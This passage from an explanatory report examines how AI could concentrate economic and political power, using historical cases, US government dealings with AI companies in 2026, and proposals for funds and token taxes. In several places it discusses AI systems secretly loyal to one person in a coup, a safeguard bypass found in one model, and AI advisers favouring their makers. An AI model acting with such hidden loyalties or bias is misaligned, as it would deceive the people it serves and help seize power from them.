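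Trammell and Patel accept that people could lose their power to withhold work, but argue that power can also come from being able to do damage. A group that is useless for production can still demand a say in the laws if it could cause enough harm when ignored. They compare this with physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. When work became less physical, people started going to the gym to stay fit. A society could similarly maintain people's power on purpose, though Trammell and Patel don't describe how, and they say it should not give people enough power to cripple the world. But enough disruptive power to restrain a government could also let a few people cause a disaster.

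Trammell and Patel also see redistribution differently from Garfinkel. He thinks it would disrupt production less after automation, giving elites more reason to fear voters. They expect taxes on capital to harm growth more than they do today. But they think a democracy that still works could share income more easily, because it would no longer have to encourage hard work by letting people keep much of what they earn. Both views can be right, and then much would depend on whether voters acted before owners had protected themselves against the voters.

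Surveillance would make disruption harder. Etzioni's *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?* describes research on China, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. Watching everybody used to require huge numbers of informants, who could be bribed or change their minds. The study covers a state that was already authoritarian, and it measures protests, not the power to vote a government out. But it suggests that the threat of revolt, on which the bargain between governments and citizens depends, could weaken long before machines replaced all workers.

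### Local politics

The economist Roger Myerson gives a different reason to worry in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes networkers, who could work from home through the internet during the pandemic, from caretakers, who had to be there in person. The number of networkers grew enormously in the twentieth century because motors replaced physical labor and electric communication made mental work more useful. Myerson thinks this large, literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI can replace exactly what networkers do, which is to take in digital information and send some back. Large companies and government departments could then operate with far fewer staff, under the direction of a small number of people.

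This could happen well before full automation, while nurses, builders and bus drivers still had jobs and paid taxes. The people who lost their jobs would be those who now carry out decisions inside large organisations and can object to them.

Myerson's remedy is to strengthen the local foundations of politics. Myerson's *Outlook for democracy and democratic institutions* (2021) argues that the essential elements of civil society are elected local governments that don't answer to the national leader. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024), also by Myerson, explains that national leaders in a successful democracy need the approval of local groups across the country, and that a mayor or governor who does well can become a serious candidate for national office. An autocrat instead chooses local leaders and rewards them for loyalty, so no rival can build a record.

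In *Hay que exigir a Putin que restablezca la democracia local en Rusia*, Myerson writes that the competitive regional elections of 1990 created a demand for accountable government that spread upwards until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Many later regional elections were fraudulent, but voters still removed a considerable fraction of the incumbents who stood again between 1995 and 2004. When Vladimir Putin became president, his first moves towards authoritarian rule were against local democracy. He ended elections for governors in 2004, after which governors and mayors depended on the Kremlin's approval instead of their voters'. Federal revenue from oil and gas was also rising during those years, so the case is consistent with both the rentier theory and Myerson's.

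Elected local governments could give citizens experienced leaders who owed nothing to the owners of AI or to the national government, although they would not restore the value of people's work. They also control things that AI companies need, such as planning permission. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere else in the world, data centres provide more than a third of the county government's general revenue. But residents complained about the noise and the power lines, and in 2025 the elected board ended developers' automatic right to build more.

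## Whether AI owners or governments would hold the power

The elected board in Loudoun County could restrain some of the richest companies in the world because a right to build depends on the government honouring it. Ownership in general also depends on government. Someone with 51% of the votes in an AI company can vote to replace the chief executive, and if he won't leave, a court will order him out and the police will remove him. Holding the shares doesn't by itself give her control of the company's chips. If the courts and the police stopped backing her, she would get only what she could persuade or force other people to hand over.

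A government that enforces property rights can therefore also cancel them.

| Method | What the owner loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Part of the income or the wealth | The top rate of American income tax reached 94% in 1944 |
| Licence or order | Permission to build or sell | The US government made Anthropic suspend two AI models in June 2026 |
| Nationalisation | The company, often with compensation | Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947 and paid the owners |
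| Arrest | Liberty, and sometimes the company too | Russia jailed the main owner of the oil company Yukos in 2003 |

Some governments can use these methods more freely than others. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them. Although Truman commanded an army, he obeyed the ruling and returned the mills at once.

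Owners can also use their money to influence who governs. A rich owner may therefore control a government or be powerless against it, and the East India Company and Yukos were each in both positions to some degree.

### The East India Company

In 1600 Queen Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants, the East India Company, a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade with the East. The company traded for a century and a half before it governed much territory. Its army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor, whom it had beaten the year before, gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. A famine in Bengal around 1770 may have killed 10 million people, and the company kept demanding taxes while it lasted. The taxes paid for soldiers, who won more territory to tax. At its peak the company had about 260,000 soldiers, and its army was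 at times twice the size of Britain's. By 1858 it controlled most of what is now India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, either directly or through treaties with local princes.

Parliament took power back from the East India Company in stages between 1773 and 1858. In 1772 the company ran short of money and asked for a government loan. Parliament agreed, and in 1773 it required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about governing India. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill that would have handed political control to a parliamentary commission, but King George III pressed the House of Lords to reject it and dismissed the ministers behind it. His next prime minister, William Pitt, created a government board in 1784 to supervise the company's rule but left the company in place. Parliament ended most of the trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833. In 1857 many of the company's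 Indian soldiers rebelled, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories and armies to the Crown.

The shareholders did well financially. In 1833 Parliament had guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year, paid by Indian taxpayers. They kept receiving it after the company no longer governed anything, until the government bought them out in 1874 at twice the face value of their stock.

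The East India Company, a private company, ruled a large part of the world, and the British state took that power back even though the company had more soldiers. But the company depended on Britain for its charter, loans and naval protection, and on Indian soldiers who could refuse orders and eventually did. An AI company with automated soldiers and its own income would have neither weakness. The transfer of power in 1858 also didn't give the people of India a say, because they couldn't vote out the British government any more than they could the company.

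### Yukos

Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank acquired Yukos in the mid-1990s, when the Russian government was short of money and let well-connected bankers take over some of its best companies for a small fraction of their value. Several of these bankers then helped pay for President Boris Yeltsin's 1996 re-election campaign. By 2003 Yukos produced a fifth of Russia's oil, and Khodorkovsky was thought to be the richest man in the country, with about $15 billion. He gave money to opposition parties, and in February 2003 he complained to President Putin about official corruption at a televised meeting. The police arrested him that October.

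The government then took the company apart through what looked like ordinary legal procedures. Tax officials claimed about $28 billion from Yukos. To collect the money, the state auctioned 77% of the company's main oil producer on 19 December 2004. The winner was a firm registered thirteen days earlier with capital of $358. It bid $9.3 billion, less than half of an outside valuation of the stake. The only other company at the auction didn't bid. Four days later Rosneft, a state oil company, bought the winner. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison and Yukos went bankrupt. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague awarded its main shareholders $50 billion, which Russia has fought in court and has not paid.

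Mikhail Khodorkovsky's oil fortune gave him a lot of power under a weak president but very little protection under a strong one who controlled the courts, the tax office and the police. Governments can't always seize a company, as Truman found when the Supreme Court ruled against his seizure of the steel mills in 1952. Oil companies are also unusually easy to seize, because the wells can't be moved and the engineers will work for whoever pays them. A government that seized an AI company would get its data centres, but the researchers might leave. If AI did the research, their departure wouldn't matter much, and the company's value would depend on whether the models obeyed their new owner.

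### Washington and the AI companies

The US government has recently used several of these methods. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, two weeks after President Trump called on Intel's chief executive to resign. It paid for the $8.9 billion stake with subsidies it had already awarded to Intel. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so it gained a claim on Intel's profits but little formal control.

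The US government's relations with Anthropic have been much worse. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. It designated the company a supply chain risk, a label officials normally keep for firms with links to hostile countries, and Anthropic went to court. Export restrictions followed, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

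On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched off both models for all customers. The government acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. By then Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on its future releases and to report malicious activity, according to a government letter described in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

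On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reported. The government had not ordered it to do so. Earlier that month, Trump had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed*. He publicly objected to the government "picking the customers", and OpenAI wrote in its announcement that this kind of access process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

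Neither company could ignore the government, and officials needed no new law to act. Anthropic lost its best products for eighteen days because of a single order. This is strong evidence that, for now, a president can overrule an AI company. It is much weaker evidence that the public is in charge, because the government followed no consistent rules, as Gold pointed out, and officials who can choose a company's customers can also favour their friends.

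Companies have more influence over Congress, which has to pass a law before it can restrain them. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to change that wording. Safety campaigners thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Some members of Congress want to go much further. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported.

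The companies also spend money on politics. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers promised more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes candidates who favour strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. A hundred million dollars can buy a lot of advertising in congressional races, but it is only 0.005% of the $2 trillion that Anthropic was worth when it went public, so AI companies could afford to spend far more. They currently spend partly against each other, which makes it easier for a legislator to defy any one of them.

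### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Governments can overrule companies because police officers, soldiers and clerks carry out their decisions. Those people also limit what a ruler can do to everyone else, because they can refuse orders. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a group of German officers seized Berlin and declared a new government. Civil servants refused Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He fled after four days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the special forces they were relying on refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and sent the troops anyway.

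The more people a plot needs, the more likely someone is to expose it. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With only 20 people, it is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Real people watch what others do, so fear can keep a thousand of them quiet. But past rulers and plotters always had to worry that people would refuse to cooperate, and someone with automated soldiers and officials might not have to.

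Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Hadshar, and their argument starts from this difference. They worry about heads of government, military leaders and the heads of AI companies, and describe three conditions that would make it easier for such people to seize power:

- The government or army relies on AI systems that are loyal to its leader personally, instead of to the law.
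- Somebody builds AI systems that seem to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to one person or a small group.
- A few people have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at things like strategy, hacking and weapons design.

Mature democracies have almost never had coups, as 80,000 Hours notes. Davidson and colleagues think this may change, because much of the protection came from the number of people who had to cooperate with a coup. They want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and independent auditors to check AI for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the best AI, and military systems that obey the law and don't all answer to one official. They argue that most powerful people should support such rules, since any of them could be the victim of someone else's coup.

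Such a coup probably wouldn't be easy. Armies would first have to hand much of their work to machines, which would take years, and people would notice. The plotters would also have to be sure that their AI shared their aims, or they would risk putting the machines in power instead of themselves.

AI soldiers trained to reject illegal orders might be better than people at refusing them, because they couldn't be bribed or frightened. But human soldiers each decide for themselves, while copies of one model would probably all make the same decision. Whoever controls the training could therefore make every copy obey such orders at once.

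The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about who should set those limits. The Pentagon argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses a lawful tool. This objection is reasonable, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company could write the limits to suit itself. But limits won't restrain the government if it can remove any it dislikes. Limits set in law and enforced by courts would at least not depend on which of the two had the stronger position that year.

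### How a company could gain the upper hand

A president can now switch off a company's best product with an order, so something would have to change before a company could defy the government. One possible change is that events move too fast for the government to respond. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge didn't order remedies until September 2025. If AI made progress ten times as fast, a five-year delay would be like waiting fifty years. Hadshar said in an 80,000 Hours interview that checks and balances evolved "to work at human speeds" and might not carry over to AI. But the June order took effect almost immediately, so faster progress would mainly weaken courts and legislatures. A president could still act quickly if officials understood what was happening.

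Governments might not hold the power, because the companies understand AI systems much better than officials do. Amazon, not a government agency, found the weakness in Fable. Officials may also come to rely on AI for advice, as the council does in the Apex story. 80,000 Hours warns that AI advisers could favour the companies that built them because of how they were trained, even if nobody intended it. Competition helps, because rival companies have the skill to find faults in each other's models, and officials can put the same question to several companies' models and compare the answers. This safeguard would be much weaker if one company's models were far ahead.

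A government could also become too dependent on a company to punish it. If the tax office, the hospitals and the air defences all ran on one company's AI, closing the company would hurt the country. The Pentagon isn't in that position, since it could turn to OpenAI and others when it fell out with Anthropic. AI companies in turn depend on suppliers of chips and computing. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at 83% in early 2026, and reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A government with authority over these suppliers could cut off an AI company's chips and computing without acting against the company directly.

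A public quarrel between Trump and Elon Musk in June 2025 showed that they depended on each other. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that takes NASA's astronauts to the space station, then withdrew the threat within hours. Trump didn't carry out his threat either.

Before their quarrel, Musk and Trump were allies. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election and then spent four months leading Trump's effort to cut federal departments. An alliance like this could be more dangerous than a company acting alone, because the company would supply the AI and the head of government would supply legal authority and command of the police and army. Each could protect the other from the institutions meant to restrain them, much as George III protected the East India Company in 1783. But such alliances are often unstable,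 because each partner threatens the other. Rival companies would have the money and a strong reason to oppose one, and courts and voters could still break it up as long as the government obeyed them.

More oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so, according to 80,000 Hours. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS in September that one government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could". He would prefer some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would begin by asking people whether to build the technology at all. Sam Altman warned the same month about one person or company using a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on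 everyone else, The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* reported.

Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, thinks that oligarchs with swarms of AI agents "could become more powerful than most governments". The events of June 2026 count against this for the United States, but most countries have no leading AI company or advanced chip factory, so their governments have nothing to license, seize or switch off. When Mythos and Fable went offline in June, customers in those countries lost access too, and their governments had no part in the decision.

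## Policies to spread the ownership and income of AI

Governments that can overrule AI companies could also share out what those companies earn, and in 2026 several people who run or finance AI companies asked them to. Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* (2026) divides the proposals into redistribution and pre-distribution. Redistribution leaves ownership unchanged and taxes the owners' income, for instance to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Pre-distribution gives everyone part of the ownership in advance. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels argue for pre-distribution because they think wages may stop being an effective way to share prosperity.

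### What the American proposals would do

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), released in April, proposed a public wealth fund, among other ideas. AI companies would help finance the fund, which would invest in AI developers and other firms that adopt AI, and citizens would receive the returns. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also suggested a four-day week and taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labour. OpenAI called the ideas exploratory. By June it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing candidates for research grants.

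In July, Sam Altman proposed that OpenAI give 5% of its shares to a national fund and encourage other AI companies to do the same (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake For U.S. Sovereign Wealth*, 2026). The plan was at an early stage and would probably need a vote in Congress. President Trump had also said he wanted the public to have a stake, without saying how large. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a fund to hold the shares, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to use them for Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that the government has begun to open for children.

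Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June that would take half the shares of every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, including data-centre and robotics firms. Each shareholder would give up the same proportion. If that also applied to voting shares, the Anthropic founders' 50.1% of the votes would fall to about 25%. Companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest, so that the public took a stake only in the AI part. Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could have more than four, according to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

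Part of the tax would continue indefinitely, although Sanders describes it as one-time. Whenever a company issued new shares, half of them would go to the government (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026). A company that wanted to pay a researcher 1,000 shares would have to issue 2,000. A start-up would owe half its shares once its AI sales reached $200 million, so its early investors would have to allow for that. In June the bill had no cosponsors, and Roll Call (2026) thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to introduce it again.

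The hedge fund Bridgewater would tax the use of AI and leave the companies' shares alone. AI companies charge for use of their models by the token, a small piece of text. In a paper published in August, Bridgewater's Greg Jensen, Nir Bar Dea and colleagues proposed a 35% tax on AI use, which they estimated could raise up to $600 billion by 2030. The government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them directly to citizens. By October Bridgewater was discussing the idea informally with politicians of both parties, according to *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax" to Fund Citizen Equity* (2026), a report on the trade site HedgeCo.Net.

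Dario Amodei would scale the policy response to the economic damage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects many workers to need long-term income support if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. He suggests either a basic income, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, or capital accounts for everyone. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside his essay starts with the accounts, even at 5% unemployment. Anthropic wants every working-age adult to eventually have an account that can hold shares in AI companies. At 10% unemployment, it would extend unemployment insurance. Beyond that, it lists basic income, public funds and shared equity as possibilities, but says it is less certain about them.

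Anthropic wants to start early because the accounts need time to grow. At a 7% return, $1,000 invested at birth becomes about $3,400 by age 18, and at 30% it becomes about $112,000. The accounts wouldn't help a 50-year-old who lost a job next year, and Anthropic accepts that they can't make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

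### How much each person would get

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that half the companies' shares would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that 5% would be worth about $700 billion. If share prices have risen a little and a 5% fund holds $800 billion, paying out 4% a year would distribute $32 billion, or about $94 for each of 340 million Americans. A $7 trillion fund would pay about $820 each at the same rate, or $1,030 at the 5% rate in Sanders's bill.

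Altman's plan might raise much less than $800 billion because it targets AI developers, not everyone who sells chips, computing or robots. If shares paid 4% a year, a 5% stake in Anthropic, at its first-day value of $2 trillion, would pay each American about $12 a year. Bridgewater's $600 billion would buy each person about $1,760 of shares, which would pay about $70 a year.

Norway's fund holds over $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, while Sanders's fund would start with about $20,600 per American.

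The payments would rise quickly if AI companies grew as they do in the scenarios. The table is based on a fund that pays out 4% of its value each year and keeps the rest of its return, and on a constant population.

| Fund at the start | Yearly return | Payment per person now | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | 7% | $94 | $126 | $170 |
| $800 billion | 30% | $94 | $950 | $9,600 |
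| $7 trillion | 7% | $820 | $1,110 | $1,490 |
| $7 trillion | 30% | $820 | $8,300 | $84,000 |

A payment of $84,000 a year would make most families rich by today's standards, but it would require the AI companies to be worth about $1,400 trillion. If their yearly profits were 5% of that, they would earn $71 trillion, nearly two-thirds of what the world now produces in a year. This is conceivable only if world output multiplies and the AI companies keep a large part of the increase.

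AI companies might not keep most of the gains from AI. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario of fast growth, competition limits each of the four AI companies to $100 billion of profit a year. Half of their combined profit would give each American about $590 a year. In that case, a fund that held only AI companies would miss most of the gains, which would go to the firms that use AI and to their customers. OpenAI's version of the fund carries less of this risk because it would also buy shares in the firms that use AI.

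People outside the United States would get nothing from any of these funds, although many of them use American AI and will compete with it. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* raises international inequality as a problem for both men's approaches. If Sanders's fund paid out 4% of its value each year, divided equally among everyone in the world, each person would receive $35 a year.

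### Taxing the machines

When capital earns nearly all income, a tax on capital is the obvious way to pay everyone else. But the tax slows economic growth when it moves money from owners who would have reinvested it to people who spend it. Full automation makes this effect larger, because machines then build more machines.

In the earlier example, the owner's machines return a third of their value each year, and she reinvests 90% of the income. She starts with 100 machines. In this version, the government taxes her income and gives the money to people who spend all of it.

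| Tax on income from machines | Yearly growth in machines | Paid out in the first year (in machines' worth) | In year 10 | In year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3.3 | 36 | 397 |
| 50% | 15% | 16.7 | 67 | 273 |

The higher tax pays people five times as much at the start, but after about 16 years the lower tax pays more. That later gain doesn't necessarily make the lower tax better, because people who have lost their wages need money right away. Amodei thinks growth will be so strong that sharing it will be harder than encouraging it. The example partly supports this, because even the 50% tax leaves growth of 15% a year, faster than China or Korea managed.

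The slowdown comes from spending the money, though, not from the change of owner. If a public fund took half the machines and reinvested 90% of their income, the total would still grow by 30% a year and the public would own half. This is the best economic argument for public ownership over taxes. The argument is weaker if owners expect the government to take more later, as they would under the part of Sanders's bill that covers newly issued shares.

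Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. A car factory needs trained workers and suppliers nearby, so moving it is expensive. An automated factory needs land, power and permits, which many countries can offer. If one country takes half of a 33% return and another takes nothing, an owner earns twice as much by building in the second. Owners can move their capital without shipping any equipment, by replacing it abroad as it wears out. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, as in Albrecht's example, the equipment left in the taxing country will be worth about a sixth as much after five years. Trammell and Patel want a worldwide tax on capital partly for this reason.

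Sanders's bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if its management and control stayed in the United States or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. Analysts consulted by The Center Square predicted that companies would move offshore anyway. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes another remedy, which bases each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country, so that a company could avoid contributing only by giving up its customers there.

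A flat tax on consumption avoids most of these problems. Suppose the tax adds 50% to all prices. An owner with $150 can buy $100 of goods today. If he invests the money at 30%, he has $195 next year, which buys $130 of goods. He still earns 30% by waiting, so the tax gives him no new reason to save less. The tax also doesn't depend on where his machines are. If the government shares out the revenue equally, everyone who spends less than the average receives more than they pay.

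But the tax leaves the machines with the same owners. The self-sufficient owner in the earlier example uses only 10 of the 50 units the machines make each year. The tax would take 3.3 of those 10, or about 7% of total output, and the machines would still grow by 30% a year. A tax office might also struggle to measure the consumption of someone who never buys anything. The tax may be acceptable to someone worried only about poverty, since 7% of a very large output is a lot, but it doesn't address the worry about who rules.

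Korinek and Lockwood (2026), whose work Growiec and colleagues review, favour consumption taxes during the transition, while labour's share of income is falling. They think governments would have to tax capital directly if AI began to use a lot of output for purposes other than human consumption.

### Which policies would last

The September 2026 paper by Growiec and colleagues compares the main proposals in one model. Production needs physical capital (K), such as chips, robots and buildings, and it needs thinking (S), which people or AI can supply:

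Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ), where θ is below 0

A negative θ makes capital and thinking gross complements, so the scarcer one earns more. While some tasks still need human thinking, people are the scarce input and keep a substantial share of income. Once AI can do all the thinking, people's share goes to zero. AI software then becomes abundant, because any available chip can run another copy, and the income goes to the owners of the chips and robots.

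For example, let α be 0.4 and θ be −1, and start with K and S both at 1, so that capital earns 40% of income. If thinking then grows a hundredfold while chips and robots grow only tenfold, output rises nearly 22-fold and capital's share rises to 87%. The software that does all the thinking earns the other 13%, and its share keeps falling as copies multiply.

This produces the following ranking for a fully automated economy:

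| Policy | Inequality in ownership | Inequality in income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or computing, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build chips and robots, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain |
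| Tax on consumption, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Lower, but the effect is weaker or less certain |
| Token tax, paid out as basic income | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Larsen and colleagues (2026) propose that governments cap the total number of robots and chips and sell permits to build them. Firms would pay before they built anything, which would make the charge harder to avoid than a tax on later profits. A tax on land is also hard to avoid, since nobody can move land abroad, but natural resources still earn only a small part of income.

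The token tax comes last because it falls on software, whose share of income is heading for zero if software becomes cheap. If one company kept a lead and charged for it, software would continue to earn a large income. Wossnig's simulation assumed this, and a levy on AI raised more than twice as much as a tax on robots. The choice between the two taxes therefore depends on whether an AI company can keep earning rent from its lead, which is still unsettled.

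Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that researchers should prioritise token taxes. They propose a surcharge at the point of sale, which a company couldn't avoid just by moving its data centres. But it would raise nothing from a self-sufficient owner, who sells no tokens, and little from people who run free models on their own computers. Bridgewater's plan would avoid part of this problem, because citizens would keep their shares after the tax stopped raising much money. If Growiec and colleagues are right, though, those citizens would do better with shares in whoever owns the chips and robots than in AI developers.

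Growiec and colleagues rank the policies without estimating how large any of the effects would be or accounting for how much each policy would slow growth. They also assume that AI systems won't take control of the economy for themselves, since no tax would matter if they did.

### A cheque or a share

An equal payment to everyone does not by itself narrow the gap between a rich person's income and a poor person's, because giving both $10,000 leaves the difference unchanged. The effect on the gap depends on who funds the payment. A fixed payment also shrinks relative to other incomes as the economy grows, unless the law ties it to something that grows too. Basic capital needs no such rule because shares rise in value along with the capital.

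Imas has a more political worry, that people who live on a cheque depend on whoever holds office. Alaska has tested this for over forty years. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund, and politicians can't spend the fund's principal. But the constitution has no provision for the yearly payment to residents. After the governor halved the payment in 2016, the state's supreme court ruled that legislators have to approve it every year like any other spending. Alaskans received $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The first payment, in 1982, was also $1,000, which then bought about three times as much.

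Alaska could afford larger payments, since $1,000 for each of its roughly 740,000 residents costs less than 1% of the fund's more than $89 billion. The state spends most of what it withdraws on public services. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) complains that Alaska's government siphons money from the fund, and also points to Russia, where President Putin is draining the national fund to pay for the war in Ukraine. Alaska's payment has nevertheless survived every governor because it is popular with voters. Growiec and colleagues expect that under any basic income, the owners of capital would lobby for payments to grow more slowly than their own income. In Saint-Paul's model, owners as a class have a reason to do so.

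Giving people shares removes that yearly decision. Jensen supports Bridgewater's version, arguing that it would give politicians less control over how and when people are paid. To take the shares away, a government would have to confiscate property from millions of named people who could sue. Elected governments have done something close to this with pensions. Argentina took over private pension accounts holding more than $20 billion in 2008, and Hungary took most of its citizens' accounts in 2010 and 2011. Both governments moved people into the state pension system, replacing savings they owned with a promise of future payments.

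Growiec and colleagues point out that basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could sell their holdings or accumulate other people's. In 1992 Russia began giving each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies, and many people quickly sold theirs for very little. If people can't sell their shares, however, they gain only from the dividends. A founder with most of the votes may prefer to spend the profits on data centres, so people would depend on the founder for this income instead of on the government.

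| Proposal | What the government takes | Who owns the shares afterwards | What a hostile government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income from taxes, as Amodei suggests | Part of profits or capital gains | The same owners as before | Stop the payments |
| Alaska's fund | A share of oil and mineral royalties | The state | Cut the payments |
| Altman's plan | 5% of AI companies' shares | A national fund | Cut the payments or spend the money elsewhere |
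| Sanders's bill | 50% of AI companies' shares | A national fund that votes the shares | Cut the payments and use the votes to direct the companies |
| Bridgewater's plan | 35% of spending on AI | Individual citizens | Stop buying shares, or take over people's holdings |
| Anthropic's accounts | Nothing specified | Individual account holders | Stop contributing, or take over people's accounts |

Sanders's bill carries the largest political risk, because a president who controlled the commission would hold half the votes in every large American AI company. In an article for the LPE Project, the legal scholars who designed its tax defend it as a way to give the public a voice inside the largest AI firms, and voters would gain influence if the government answered to them. The rule limiting each party to four seats on the commission is weak protection. The law sets a similar limit for the Federal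 Trade Commission, and Trump dismissed both of its Democratic members in 2025.

A fund that had to vote with each company's directors, as the government agreed to do on most matters at Intel, would be less useful to a would-be autocrat but would leave executives in charge. No version of the fund removes both dangers, and experience in the oil states suggests that the result would depend mostly on how well courts and elections worked before the money arrived.

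### Whether a public stake would protect AI companies

Some critics suspect that the companies would gain more from a public stake than the public would. dpa-AFX describes Altman's offer as partly an effort to secure good relations with the Trump administration at a time of growing political scrutiny. A company worth $1 trillion would give up $50 billion under Altman's plan and $500 billion under Sanders's. If handing over 5% made a 50% tax about ten percentage points less likely, the company would break even on average.

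Critics of Bridgewater's plan similarly complained that requiring the government to buy AI shares would be another form of support for the industry. Steady government purchases would raise share prices, so existing shareholders would get back part of what the tax had taken from their companies. Critics also doubted that anyone could measure AI use well enough to tax it.

Ownership could also make a government a more lenient regulator, which Windfall Trust calls a problem of skewed incentives. If a safety rule lowered the combined value of AI companies by $1 trillion, a government with no stake would lose only some future tax. A 5% fund would lose $50 billion, and a 50% fund would lose $500 billion, or about $1,470 per American. Voters who received payments from the fund would notice the loss. But a 50% stake would also let the commission order the safety measures itself, without waiting for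 Congress or the courts.

Norway avoids this conflict by investing its fund only abroad, across thousands of companies, so its ministers seldom regulate the firms that the fund owns. An American fund could also spread its money across many companies, as OpenAI's paper partly suggests. Citizens would then share in the gains from AI wherever those gains ended up, but the government would have to buy most of the shares instead of taking them from AI companies. Because the government already runs a deficit, economists on the left and the right have warned that it would have to borrow to buy them, Prospect reports. Sanders's fund would need no borrowing, and his office says that companies, not taxpayers, would bear any fall in share prices. A fall would still reduce the payments to citizens, and it might come in the year that people most needed them.

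## How to estimate the chance of extreme concentration

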